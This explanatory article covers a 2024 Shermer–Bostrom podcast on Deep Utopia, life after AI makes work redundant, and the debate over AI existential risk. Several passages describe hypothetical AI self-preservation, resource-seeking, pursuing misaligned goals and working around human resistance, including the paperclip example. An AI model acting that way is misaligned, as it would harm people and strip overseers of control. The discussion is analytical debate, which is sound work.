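# Nick Bostrom and Michael Shermer on Deep Utopia: the 2024 podcast interview

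## The interview, its participants and the published record

On 16 April 2024 *The Michael Shermer Show*, the podcast of the American magazine *Skeptic*, released an interview with the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom about his new book, *Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World*. In the book, Bostrom imagines that people build machines far cleverer than themselves, keep them safe, govern them well and make good use of the resulting wealth, after which nobody needs to work. He asks what people would then live for. Most writing about the long-term future of artificial intelligence, including his own earlier work, deals instead with what might go wrong. The host, Michael Shermer, founded *Skeptic* and has argued for years against predictions of AI catastrophe, but he does not believe in utopias either.

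Episode 423 of the show has two titles. Skeptic magazine's older website, which has the fullest account of the episode, calls it *Nick Bostrom — Life and Meaning in a Solved World*. Podcast directories list it as *An AI... Utopia?* (Shermer and Bostrom, 2024), with a running time of an hour and 45 minutes. Ideapress had published *Deep Utopia* in March, and Bostrom also discussed the book on other podcasts, including Clearer Thinking.

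A few terms recur throughout the debate. *Superintelligence* means an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, which could happen even if people survive. *Technological maturity* is the state in which a civilisation has nearly all the technological capabilities that are physically possible. Bostrom uses *solved world* to mean a future in which technology and good government have removed the practical problems people now face.

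The terms *post-scarcity* and *post-instrumentality* are also easy to confuse. In a post-scarcity economy, material goods are so plentiful that people can have almost all they want, though they might still have to bring up their children or keep fit through their own effort. Post-instrumentality, the condition that interests Bostrom in *Deep Utopia* (2024), goes further because no practical purpose requires human effort, at work or outside it.

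### The two men

Bostrom, born in Helsingborg in 1973, studied philosophy, physics, logic and computational neuroscience, and in 2005 founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that its funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of that paid a few researchers for three years. At first they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. In the early 2010s Bostrom began a book on catastrophic risks, and its chapter on AI grew into the whole project.

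In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a machine of virtually any level of intelligence could have virtually any final goal. He adds that most final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, since a machine that stays switched on, keeps its goals unchanged and gathers resources will do better at almost anything. His best-known illustration, which he first used in 2003, is an AI built to make paperclips that runs out of raw materials and starts using any atoms it can reach, including those in people. The book became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, wrote that it was the best thing he had seen on AI risk.

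Skeptic introduces Bostrom as an Oxford professor and the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed on the day the episode came out. In its closing statement, the institute blames "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy", a phrase that Al-Sibai (2025) repeats in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*. But a former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that the institute constantly suffered for being uncooperative, and Ough reports both accounts. The interview probably took place after the faculty's decision, because its topics include a Google controversy of February 2024. Skeptic's published list of topics does not include the institute's troubles. Bostrom now works at the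 Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit that he founded.

Shermer, born in 1954, is a historian of science by training. He co-founded the Skeptics Society in 1992 and is the founding publisher of its magazine, *Skeptic*, which usually criticises pseudoscience and supernatural claims. He is also a former born-again Christian and evangelist, and this influences his reaction to technological paradises. In *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, a July 2024 essay in *Skeptic*, he remarks that they sound a bit too much like religion.

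Shermer had disputed Bostrom's earlier book seven years before the interview, in a March 2017 Scientific American column titled *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, where he criticized Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky by name. He argued that doomsday requires a long series of events, all of which must happen. Somebody must build a machine of human ability, the machine must understand itself, improve itself and start consuming resources, and people must then fail to shut it down. He added that AI had developed more slowly than its forecasters expected, which left time to build in checks. He also thought the pessimists were attributing human psychology to machines. In his view, ambition is a product of evolution, and a computer would need emotions before it could "want" something.

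The point about slow progress was defensible in 2017 but no longer is. Al-Sibai reports that Bostrom said in 2025 that the speed of the past several years had impressed him. The argument from the chain of events does not depend on speed, though faster progress leaves less time to break a link.

Shermer has given space to people who disagree with him about the danger of AI. In 2017 Skeptic ran a special section on the subject, with his own article beside one by Matthew Graves on why people should be concerned. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, called Shermer's case "a jumble of misconstrued ideas" with little bearing on the problems that safety researchers study. In August 2026, in Skeptic's *Are We Building a God?*, Shermer pressed the writer Robert Wright on whether human extinction was a realistic possibility or "science-fiction doomerism".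 That November the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose arguments Shermer had borrowed in 2017, joined him in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

### What survives of the conversation

A machine transcript covers the first two minutes, in which Bostrom recalls how few people were working on alignment when *Superintelligence* was published. Other accounts support this. Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger since at least 2008, but as Ough tells it, researchers at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute were among the first to run experiments on alignment instead of only theorising about it. One of them, Jan Leike, went on to help create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers that people prefer. Every major language model came to rely on it. The institute is not neutral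 about its own influence, but it hardly exaggerates when it writes in its closing statement that topics once on the margins of one philosophy department now occupy leading AI companies and government agencies.

The published record of the interview is thin after the first two minutes. In August 2026, more than two years after the release, the transcript section of Skeptic's *An AI... Utopia?* still read "Coming soon". The same words appear under Shermer's 2026 episodes with Wright and Pinker, so they look more like a standard placeholder than a sign that a transcript is coming. The podcast app Metacast advertises a transcript of the episode, but its public listing shows none and gives a running time of two hours and 46 minutes, about an hour longer than the length given elsewhere.

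The surviving record is a list of twenty topics on Skeptic's older website and a list of nine on the newer one. The lists include the questions Shermer raised but almost none of Bostrom's answers.

The long list may not be a reliable record even of the questions Shermer asked. Its twenty topics would average about five minutes each in a 105-minute interview, and several could fill a book. One entry quotes three sentences from Yudkowsky that also appear at the start of Shermer's July 2024 essay. The list may well have grown out of his preparatory notes, in which case he could have skipped or rushed through some topics. The short list leaves out boredom, the purpose of life and the alignment problem. Readers have to turn to the two men's published work for their arguments.

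### The topics

The long list begins with two appeals from March 2023, both reactions to the sudden progress of chatbots. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit separate from Bostrom's similarly named institute, published an open letter a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They worried about machine-made propaganda, the loss of jobs (including fulfilling ones), nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace people, and the loss of control over civilisation. More than 33,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

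Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short. In a TIME article published on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt. He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was the death of everyone on Earth. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he argued that a failure with a superhuman machine would leave nobody to learn from it, so the first critical attempt has to succeed. He saw no sign of the necessary care, and wrote that if the field were held to the standards of an ordinary bridge, all of it would have to close the next day. The interview opens with this warning although *Deep Utopia* describes a future in which everything turns out well, which is less surprising given that Bostrom also wrote *Superintelligence*.

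The next topics are "Utopia, Dystopia, Protopia", whether living in a perfect world would be boring, and what purpose life would have for people who lived forever and lacked nothing. *Protopia* is the writer Kevin Kelly's word for a state that is not perfect but gets slightly better each year, and Shermer has adopted it as his own position. Bostrom wrote *Deep Utopia* to answer the questions about boredom and purpose.

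The next group of topics is economic and includes "trekonomics", a nickname for the economy of *Star Trek*, where machines called replicators make food and goods on request and money has lost most of its use. Shermer counters with two reasons why plenty might not satisfy anyone. One is the *hedonic treadmill*, the tendency of people to return towards their earlier level of happiness after their circumstances change. The other is the *positional good*, whose value depends on having more of it, or a better one, than other people. Replicators could not, for example, give everyone the largest house in the street. Skeptic frames the question as whether people will ever be satisfied with "enough".

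Shermer also lists the overpopulation scare of the 1960s, when popular authors predicted mass famine, and today's "birth dearth", the fall in birth rates across much of the world. He may have meant both as a caution against forecasts. In the Scientific American column he had put the historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions at zero percent. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

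The list names three speculative space technologies. Von Neumann probes, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, are spacecraft that would spread from star to star by building copies of themselves from material they found. O'Neill cylinders, proposed by the physicist Gerard O'Neill, are huge habitats that would rotate to simulate gravity. A Dyson sphere, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a shell or swarm of collectors around a star that would capture most of its light. If such things are possible, and the galaxy is as old and large as it appears, we might expect someone to have built them already. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why astronomers see no trace of anyone.

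In 2008 Bostrom published a paper on why he hoped the search for extraterrestrial life would find nothing. The Future of Humanity Institute counts it among its key works. He argued that something evidently stops dead matter from turning into civilisations that fill the galaxy. If life proved to be common, that obstacle would be more likely to lie at a later stage, perhaps one that humanity has yet to reach.

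*Mind uploading*, the next topic, means copying the structure of a brain into a computer so that the person's mind runs there. Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg published a technical roadmap for it in 2008, calling it whole brain emulation. Skeptic added to the topic list a passage from Shermer's book *Heavens on Earth* (2018), in which he judges the task too vast. The topic after that is examples of technological maturity. Bostrom's examples in *Deep Utopia* include reversing ageing, having any kind of sensory experience on demand, and precisely controlling one's own moods and motives.

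Three items concern the AI of the day. The first, which Skeptic calls "Google's Gemini AI debacle", took place in February 2024, when users found that Google's Gemini model, when asked for historical pictures, produced images such as Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Google had tuned the model to show a variety of people but had failed to allow for cases where variety was plainly wrong. Within days, it suspended the model's ability to generate pictures of people. The other two items are large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of writing, and the succession from ChatGPT to GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was still more than a year from release.

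The Gemini affair was a small failure of alignment, because the model did what its makers had trained it to do but the result was not what they wanted. Shermer's list continues with the general alignment problem and the question of whose values an AI should have, which a technical solution would not answer. Bostrom had considered several answers in *Superintelligence*. An AI might do what is morally right, if it could work out what that is. It might follow what Yudkowsky calls humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Or it might follow that volition except where doing so would be morally impermissible.

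The list ends with consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers coined the phrase "hard problem" for the problem of explaining why the physical activity of a brain comes with inner experience. Without an answer, it is difficult to say whether an AI could be conscious or how anyone would tell. Shermer asks both questions, having already asked what legal and ethical status an AI should have. In his other work, Bostrom holds that consciousness does not require a biological brain and that sentience comes in degrees. In 2022, he and the researcher Carl Shulman published a set of propositions on how a society might live with digital minds.

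## Bostrom's answer: plenty, boredom and purpose when AI does all the work

The questions on Skeptic's list that bear most directly on *Deep Utopia* are those about "enough", boredom and purpose. Bostrom answered much the same questions in other interviews in 2024. The closest in time is The Jeff Bullas Show's *Philosophy and AI*. An earthquake alert in New York interrupts it, which dates the recording to 5 April, eleven days before Skeptic released its episode. Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024) came out in August and covers more of the argument.

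The interviews are a useful check on the book because Bostrom speaks for himself in them, whereas a line in the book is not always his settled opinion. He wrote the book as a week of lectures by an older version of himself, which three friends gatecrash and then discuss at the public baths. The students raise many of the objections. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*, this format let Bostrom keep some distance from his own ideas and criticize them from several sides.

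### Will people ever have enough?

The economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930) that within a century people would be four to eight times richer and would work about fifteen hours a week. Incomes grew as he forecast, but Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people now work only perhaps 25% less. They have taken some of their gains as weekends, longer schooling, parental leave and longer retirements, but have spent most of them on consumption. Bostrom's summary was that "greed has triumphed over sloth". Much of the spending goes on positional goods such as cars and clothes, and keeping up costs more as the neighbours buy better ones.

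Keynes himself thought people could satisfy their needs for food, shelter and comfort, but he allowed that the desire to be superior to others might have no limit. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both, because if one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds one of 210 metres, the first then has to add another 20.

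Bostrom accepts that some people would never have enough, and he does not define a solved world as one in which everybody gets everything they want. But he doesn't think these people would keep working. Today a person who wants more can usually get it by earning more. Once machines do every job better and more cheaply, nobody will pay for human labour, so a person who wants a longer yacht won't be able to earn it by working. The exceptions are jobs where customers care who does the work. They may pay extra for something made by hand, or prefer to watch human athletes even if robots run faster. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he adds priests, prostitutes and politicians to these exceptions.

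This explains why greed would not keep people in work, but it does not show that they would be content. To show that, Bostrom must also assume that technology will eventually let people change their own minds as easily as their surroundings. He told Bullas that people could increase their ability to take pleasure in things, which would get round the hedonic treadmill. They could presumably also weaken their craving for rank. Whether they would choose to is less clear, because someone who wants the largest yacht in the world does not usually want to stop wanting it. Still, the stakes would be low. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the losers in a contest for scarce status symbols would still have palaces the size of planets.

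### Losing jobs and losing reasons

On his launch page for the book, Bostrom asks what a greyhound would do with the mechanical lure if the dog caught it. People face the same problem in two degrees, which he calls *shallow redundancy* and *deep redundancy*.

Shallow redundancy is the loss of paid work, which would be serious for many people. In a paper on Bostrom's book, Agatonović (2025) points out that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation. But Bostrom considers this problem "relatively superficial", according to the philosopher Matthew Hammerton, who reviewed the book in November 2024. Bostrom's remedy is a leisure culture, in which schools and customs would prepare people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport, food and the arts instead of preparing them for jobs. He supports the idea with historical cases of groups that lived without employment, and Hammerton finds this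 part of the book persuasive.

The leisure culture works only if people still have reasons for their leisure activities. People do most hobbies and domestic tasks partly to get something else, such as health, knowledge or a pleasant home, and sufficiently advanced technology could supply those things without the effort. In deep redundancy, people lose these reasons for effort as well as the need to work.

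Suppose a woman loses her job to a machine and uses the time to exercise at the gym for an hour a day because she wants a stronger heart and muscles. Bostrom gave Bullas the example of a pill with the same physiological effects as exercise. (In the book, tiny robots condition the body during sleep.) With such a pill, she would lose her original reason for going to the gym.

She might reply that she also enjoys the exercise and feels wonderful afterwards. The pill does not remove that reason to exercise, but Bostrom then imagines what he calls a *plastic utopia*, where people can choose what they feel and think and what sort of creatures they are. There she could have those feelings without exercising, and without side effects or addiction. Bostrom says the same of a climber who puts up with sore feet for the joy of reaching the summit.

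Finally, she might say that she wants to have earned her fitness. No pill can provide that, because she cares partly about how she becomes fit. But her effort no longer gets her anything else that she couldn't get more easily. She is following a rule she made for herself, much as a golfer does, and the question is whether that is reason enough to exercise. Bostrom does not say she should stay at home. He claims that shortcuts like this pill raise doubts about whether an activity is worth doing, and that they exist for most of the things people now do.

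Learning is one of them, though the shortcut is a long way off. Bostrom explained to Bi that a machine that installed knowledge in a brain would have to read the connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, calculate how to add the new knowledge without damaging the old or altering the person's character, and then physically change perhaps trillions of connections. He thinks this is a task for mature superintelligence, so until then people will have to go on reading and thinking.

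Bringing up children is harder to give up. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, describes Bostrom's case of an AI nanny who is better for a child than any parent, and even has the right flaws. Parents who insisted on raising their child themselves would then do the child some harm. Bostrom gave Bi a partial answer in 2025. If a robot secretly replaced a parent and nobody noticed, he said, something of value might still be lost, because the relationship between those two people would have ended. That is a good reason for a father not to hand over his ten-year-old, but a weaker one for a newborn, who has hardly any relationship to continue.

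Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's hard outer shell, which holds the soft parts together. Everyone who has ever lived has had to do things in order to eat, stay healthy or help other people, and nobody knows what shape a human life would take without those needs.

### Would it be boring?

Boredom is a feeling, and people in a plastic utopia could remove it. Even if they couldn't, some would suffer from it more than others. In a Times of Israel blog post about the book, Daniel S. Smith lists some of Bostrom's humbler suggestions for people who bore easily, including sandcastles, bird-watching and witty conversation. Bostrom also describes a friend who writes papers on many subjects, attends all kinds of conferences and never seems bored. Bostrom adds that even a life of brawling, overeating and sleeping late could be a lot better than one of poverty or drudgery under a cruel boss.

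But a life might be uninteresting even if the person living it never felt bored. A man whose brain had been adjusted so that he found a blank wall fascinating for a thousand years would have no complaints, yet most of us would think he was missing something. Alexander regards this as the real problem. People in a deep utopia could feel as happy and full of meaning as they liked, and their feelings might still be mistaken, or even contemptible.

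To fill people's time with things that deserve their interest, superintelligent machines could make new art faster than anybody could look at it, and people could improve their own minds until they could appreciate works far beyond Shakespeare. But over a billion years, a person might exhaust the kinds of art worth having, as well as the individual works. Bostrom is unsure whether this would happen. He suggests, among other things, that people could adjust their standards as they went along and learn to care about ever finer differences. This seems to me his weakest suggestion, because standards that people can lower whenever they run short of interesting things would hardly limit what counts as interesting.

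One of his better replies is that some pleasures do not depend on novelty. A reader may get most of what Shakespeare offers in a few decades, but Bostrom sees no reason why the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on one's 200th birthday, should be worth less than a cup drunk a century earlier. Another is that people already live with a falling rate of discovery. He admits to his students that no lecture will be as new to them as a toy xylophone was when they were one. Adults do miss childhood, but he thinks they mostly miss being looked after and having time to play. He compares a life that has stopped developing to a kaleidoscope, which produces endless new patterns by fixed rules. He suggested to Bi that people with very long lives might ration their discoveries and keep some mysteries unsolved, like bottles of a rare champagne.

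Bostrom also questions the viewpoint behind this complaint. He told Bullas that the question is which utopia is best to live in, and that this may not be the one that is most interesting to look at. Wars and disasters make better stories than peaceful afternoons. This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it. The man with the wall is dull to watch, but many people would also refuse to change places with him, even if he promised them that they would enjoy it.

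### Five rings of defence

Bostrom's general reply is a set of five values that he adds one at a time. The Independent uses his phrase for them, "five rings of defence" against futility. The book lists them as hedonic valence, experience texture, autotelic activity, artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement. He described them in plainer words on Clearer Thinking, where he first set aside the end of disease, poverty and other suffering, though he thinks that alone might be reason enough to want such a world.

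*Hedonic valence* is how good or bad an experience feels. Bostrom admits that pleasure is a trite answer, but he suspects it may be the most important one. People who look down on it are usually thinking of drug addicts, and he believes many would change their minds if they could try the pleasures of a technologically mature world. Nobody can check this at present, and a strong enough pleasure would change people's minds whether or not they were right to change them.

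*Experience texture* is everything in an experience other than how pleasant it is. For example, someone might take pleasure in beauty, in understanding a truth or in admiring goodness. Bostrom notes that some traditional ideas of heaven consist of this kind of experience, in the form of loving contemplation of God. A person in this state has rich experiences but still does nothing.

*Autotelic activity* is activity worth doing for its own sake. Making music may be good in itself, even if a machine could produce the same sounds. *Artificial purpose* gives such activity a direction. Golfers have no need to get a ball into eighteen holes. They adopt the goal to have something to strive for, and the goal itself requires them to hit the ball with a club rather than carry it to the hole. People in a solved world could do the same with any goal they liked by ruling out help from AI. If they found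 it hard to care about the goal, they could even use technology to make themselves care.

Mountaineering shows that the device already works. Alexander observes that a helicopter can take people up Everest, but climbers do not feel that this makes the climb pointless. Chess is better evidence, because computers overtook the best human players in the 1990s and people still play chess and watch others play.

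*Sociocultural entanglement* covers a person's ties to other people, communities and traditions. Bostrom relies on it most when he argues that some purposes would survive without anyone having to invent them.

### Purposes that would remain

Bostrom calls a purpose natural if it exists whether or not anyone wants to have a purpose. Brushing one's teeth is an everyday example. Technology would remove most natural purposes, but it could not remove those that require a particular person to act.

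On Clearer Thinking, he explained the principle using a hypothetical case with two people. Suppose A wants B to have what B wants, and B wants A to do something personally. If A sends a robot instead, B does not get what B wanted, and so neither does A, which means A has to do it personally. Greenberg, the host, gave the example of a wedding speech. If the speaker has an AI write it, the guests may hear a better speech, but the couple do not get what they asked for.

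Traditions often work in the same way. If a community built robots to perform its rituals, the ceremonies might continue but the tradition might still be lost, because the tradition was that the members took part. Similarly, people who want to honour their ancestors have to think about them personally. The same is true of a promise to do something in person. If a son told his dying mother that he would visit her grave, he would not keep his promise by sending a machine.

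Bostrom expects that reasons like these would count for more in a solved world than they do now. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day although the sun hides them. At present people are rightly busy with pain, injustice and earning a living. If those demands went away, he thinks, people would notice quieter values, such as loyalty to the past or the beauty of a well-shaped life, and it would be reasonable to care about them more. This may be his most attractive idea, but it assumes these values already exist. A critic could say that people would just be treating trivial concerns as important because they had run out of serious ones.

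People who have purposes may still lack meaningful lives. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life involves orienting oneself towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Hammerton explains that Bostrom accepts that, on Metz's account, people whose efforts were wholly redundant would lack an essential ingredient of meaning. But Bostrom asks why it would not be enough for them to love and appreciate the good, which they could do better than we can. He then proposes his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Roughly, a life has meaning if it has a purpose that encompasses much of that life and is grounded in something beyond it. Such a purpose need not involve producing anything.

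### The critics

Alexander finds some of the invented purposes "a little gimmicky". In his example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber will have someone to save. Bostrom partly agreed, telling Clearer Thinking that the case of A and B is perhaps "a bit hokey" but that subtler versions are common.

He is right that they are common, but the ordinary cases differ from the pledge. A grandmother who hopes her grandchildren will remember her is not trying to give them something to do. The pledge seems hollow because its author makes it to give the climber a purpose, and the climber knows it. If that is why, people in a solved world could not produce natural purposes whenever they ran short, and would depend on the friendships, families and traditions they already had.

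Alexander also doubts whether sport would survive. If scientists understood genes and training completely, a computer could tell a weightlifter exactly how much she could lift in two years, and whoever missed the fewest training sessions would win. With artificial bodies, the winner might be whoever could afford the best one. Chess is not a counterexample, because chess players still do not know who will win. Religion has a similar problem, since a superintelligence might find out which religion, if any, is true. Alexander prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, of zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls can die. That raises the hard question of whether anyone should rescue a climber who changes his mind at the bottom of a crevasse.

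The other common complaint is that Bostrom never reaches a conclusion. In the story, a college dean cancels the last lecture before the fictional Bostrom can reveal the meaning of life. In The Spectator Australia's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024), the critic regrets the lack of "guru-like nuggets", and a reviewer quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* calls the ending an "abrupt oops". Bostrom answered Bullas that he had written a book of questions. He presents some of the early possibilities as unappealing so that readers will examine their reactions. He also hopes that if a laboratory, a government or humanity ever has to choose a long-term future, the people responsible will read the book first and begin in a generous, open-minded mood.

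That is a fair reply to anyone who wanted a revelation, but it does not answer Hammerton's more precise objection. Bostrom suggests that enormous pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning, but he never says how much of them it would take. The people he hopes to advise would need to know this to judge whether a plan for the future that gave up some meaning for more pleasure was good or terrible.

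Hanson instead thinks Bostrom asks what people like himself would enjoy, and has little to offer anyone who cares about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. Beings far more advanced than us would probably not share the values of a present-day academic. Davis agrees that people would not stay recognisably human for long, and wonders whose world the book describes. In his review of the book, Peter McCluskey thinks Bostrom missed an opportunity by mentioning only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. If those cultures are right, losing purpose may not matter much. Bostrom does accept that a good life in such a world would differ greatly from a familiar human one, and that people might have to give up some of their values.

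Shermer recommends aiming for a world slightly better than this one. Bostrom argued on Clearer Thinking that if people keep making small improvements for long enough, they arrive at a solved world anyway. He said such improvements are easy to approve of, and gave the example of the present world without childhood leukaemia. When Greenberg described a tribe whose afterlife was said to be ordinary life with cows that gave more milk, Bostrom replied that anyone who got there would start to dream of sweeter fruit and then of a softer bed.

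## Shermer's answer: small improvements rather than utopia or catastrophe

Shermer set out his own position in the protopia essay, which Skeptic published on 26 July 2024, about three months after the interview. He mentions neither the interview nor *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom's book about a future in which everything goes well. He took much of the text, in places almost word for word, from his 2017 article *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, and both pieces present Bostrom as the inventor of the paperclip machine and someone who warns about the dangers of AI.

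In 2017, Torres had objected to this way of sorting people. Shermer counts the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a utopian and seems to count Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky as dystopians. But Kurzweil has serious worries about superintelligence, and the other three have described how good life could be if a superintelligence shared our values. Bostrom has since written a book on the subject, so Torres was right about him at least.

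### Protopia

Kelly believes in progress that makes each year better than the last by "just a micro amount". Shermer gives the example of cars, which people in the 1950s expected to fly. They still don't, but manufacturers have added seat belts, air bags, anti-lock brakes, catalytic converters, satellite navigation, rear-view cameras and about twenty other things. No single addition changed the world, but few drivers would want to go back to cars without them.

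Kelly also argues that such changes should add up to progress even though people can use any tool for harm. The first stone hammer gave people a new choice, to kill with it or to build with it. It increased their power to do both, but Kelly counts the choice itself as a good, and thinks it makes the overall effect very slightly positive. This is plausible for hammers, because one person's bad choice does limited damage and everyone else can go on building, but much less plausible for a technology with which one bad choice could kill everybody.

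Two of Shermer's examples also fit his thesis less well than he thinks. His list of improvements to the car ends with fully autonomous driving, which is a small step from the best driver-assistance system but would put lorry drivers out of work. He also quotes Kelly's recollection of going through old magazines to see what people had predicted for the Web. Most had expected better television and missed that users would produce most of the content. Kelly expects the next version to differ from the Web as much as the Web differed from television, which would be a much larger change than the small improvements Shermer describes.

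Shermer complains that technological utopianism sounds like religion, and he mainly has Kurzweil and his followers in mind. Kurzweil holds that the rate of technological change is itself accelerating, and that the world will eventually change more in a year than in all its previous history. His followers expect machines to end poverty, conquer death and spread through the universe, with humans or their successors finally becoming all-knowing and all-powerful. Shermer, a former evangelist, would naturally recognise the pattern. The resemblance is a good reason to suspect that people believe these predictions because they want to, but it cannot show that the predictions are false. The complaint applies less to *Deep Utopia*, because Bostrom asks what a solved world would be like without promising that one is coming.

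### Would an AI want anything?

Shermer gives seven reasons for doubting that AI threatens human existence, and four of them concern AI's motives. One is that computers do not need emotions, which he describes as an evolutionary shortcut. Animals had to react to danger before they could calculate the odds, and a brain that must fit through the birth canal has limited room for calculation, so natural selection produced fear, anger and disgust. Shermer thinks nobody except perhaps a terrorist would program these into a computer. He adds Pinker's remark that people who fear AI imagine it with the psychology of an "alpha male" who wants to depose his masters.

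Shermer's most interesting argument comes from the science writer Michael Chorost. Chorost argues that an AI without feelings cannot want anything, including to turn people into paperclips. If it does have feelings, people can reward and punish it, and it will have to develop a moral sense to survive in a world that humans dominate. By the time it could think of covering the Earth with solar panels, it would know that doing so was wrong. Shermer then asks why a machine with moral emotions should not also be cooperative and even altruistic. He borrows the philosopher Peter Singer's "escalator of reason", the idea that anyone who starts to reason about right and wrong ends up caring about more and more others.

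Torres answers the first half of the dilemma by pointing out that a bulldozer with its throttle wedged forward by a shoe will flatten a city without feeling anything. Torres also uses the risk scholar Olle Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which does not need emotions to reach its target. The dispute is partly about what "want" means. In everyday speech, wanting something usually includes feeling drawn to it. In the literature on AI safety, a system has a goal if it reliably picks the actions that bring about a certain result, regardless of what, if anything, it feels. The paperclip machine needs a goal only in this second sense.

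Shermer could reply that these are poor models of a danger to humanity. Anyone who reaches the cab can remove the shoe, and the bulldozer has no plan to prevent it. A machine that threatened everyone would have to foresee resistance and work around it for months, and perhaps only creatures with feelings can do this. But Shermer's own essay points out that IBM's Watson beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without knowing that it was playing a game. Watson thus overcame the efforts of two clever people without having any feelings about them. A quiz is much simpler than the world, so this doesn't settle the matter, but Shermer's argument requires feelings to become necessary somewhere between the two, and he doesn't explain why they would.

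The other half of the dilemma has a different weakness, which is that knowing that an act is wrong does not stop everyone from committing it. Punishment helps only while the punishers are stronger than the one they punish. Humans have moral emotions and have been on Singer's escalator for a long time, yet builders still destroy ant colonies to make room for suburbs, as Torres notes, without hating ants. Shermer quotes the film-maker James Barrat, who makes the same point about field mice. Shermer could answer that Singer is also famous for defending animals, so the escalator may eventually lead people to protect them, though too late for the animals killed before then.

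Pinker's argument is hard to reconcile with Singer's escalator. In a passage that Torres quotes more fully than Shermer does, Pinker says that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". Bostrom starts from the same premise in *Superintelligence*. Pinker concludes from it that there is no reason to expect an intelligent machine to want power, whereas Bostrom sees no reason to expect kindness and adds that power would be useful to the machine whatever its goal. If the premise is right, intelligence alone will not make a machine moral, and Shermer has to give up either Pinker's argument or Singer's.

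Shermer was still asking about motives in 2026. According to Skeptic, he pressed Robert Wright in their episode on why a superintelligence would seek power, and his November episode with Pinker covers whether greater intelligence brings a desire for it. Wright argues that deep learning resembles evolution, because the networks find solutions for themselves and sometimes recreate abilities that natural selection built into human brains. This bears directly on Shermer's point about emotions. If Wright is right, it matters less that nobody has a reason to program drives into an AI, since nobody programmed them into animals either.

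### Could clever people make such a stupid mistake?

One of Shermer's reasons comes from Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which calls the AI doomsday argument self-refuting. Pinker says it assumes that humans are brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but "so moronic" that they give it control of the universe without testing it, and that the AI can rewire brains but causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

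Evidence in Shermer's own essay weakens the half about people. He recommends a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, that lists four kinds of risk worth discussing. One is accidents within organisations, such as Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the *Challenger* space shuttle. Very capable engineers built all three. Another is that competition could push companies and armies to hand control to AI systems too soon. The Gemini pictures on Shermer's list of interview topics are a trivial example of capable people making mistakes. Google has some of the world's best AI researchers, but it released the product without noticing an obvious flaw. Shermer could fairly reply that Google stopped the model from making pictures of people soon after users exposed the flaw.

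The half about the machine depends on what kind of mistake the machine makes. Some of the older examples involve misunderstanding, such as the self-driving car Torres describes, whose passenger asks to reach the airport as quickly as possible and arrives covered in vomit. Pinker is right that a superintelligence would know better than to take such a request literally. But it could understand exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else, if its training had given it a slightly different goal. Torres compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to somebody 90% similar to the right person. That comparison probably overstates the danger, since many human values seem to survive small errors better than phone numbers do. It does show that understanding people is different from sharing their aims, which Pinker's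 remark about goals already implies.

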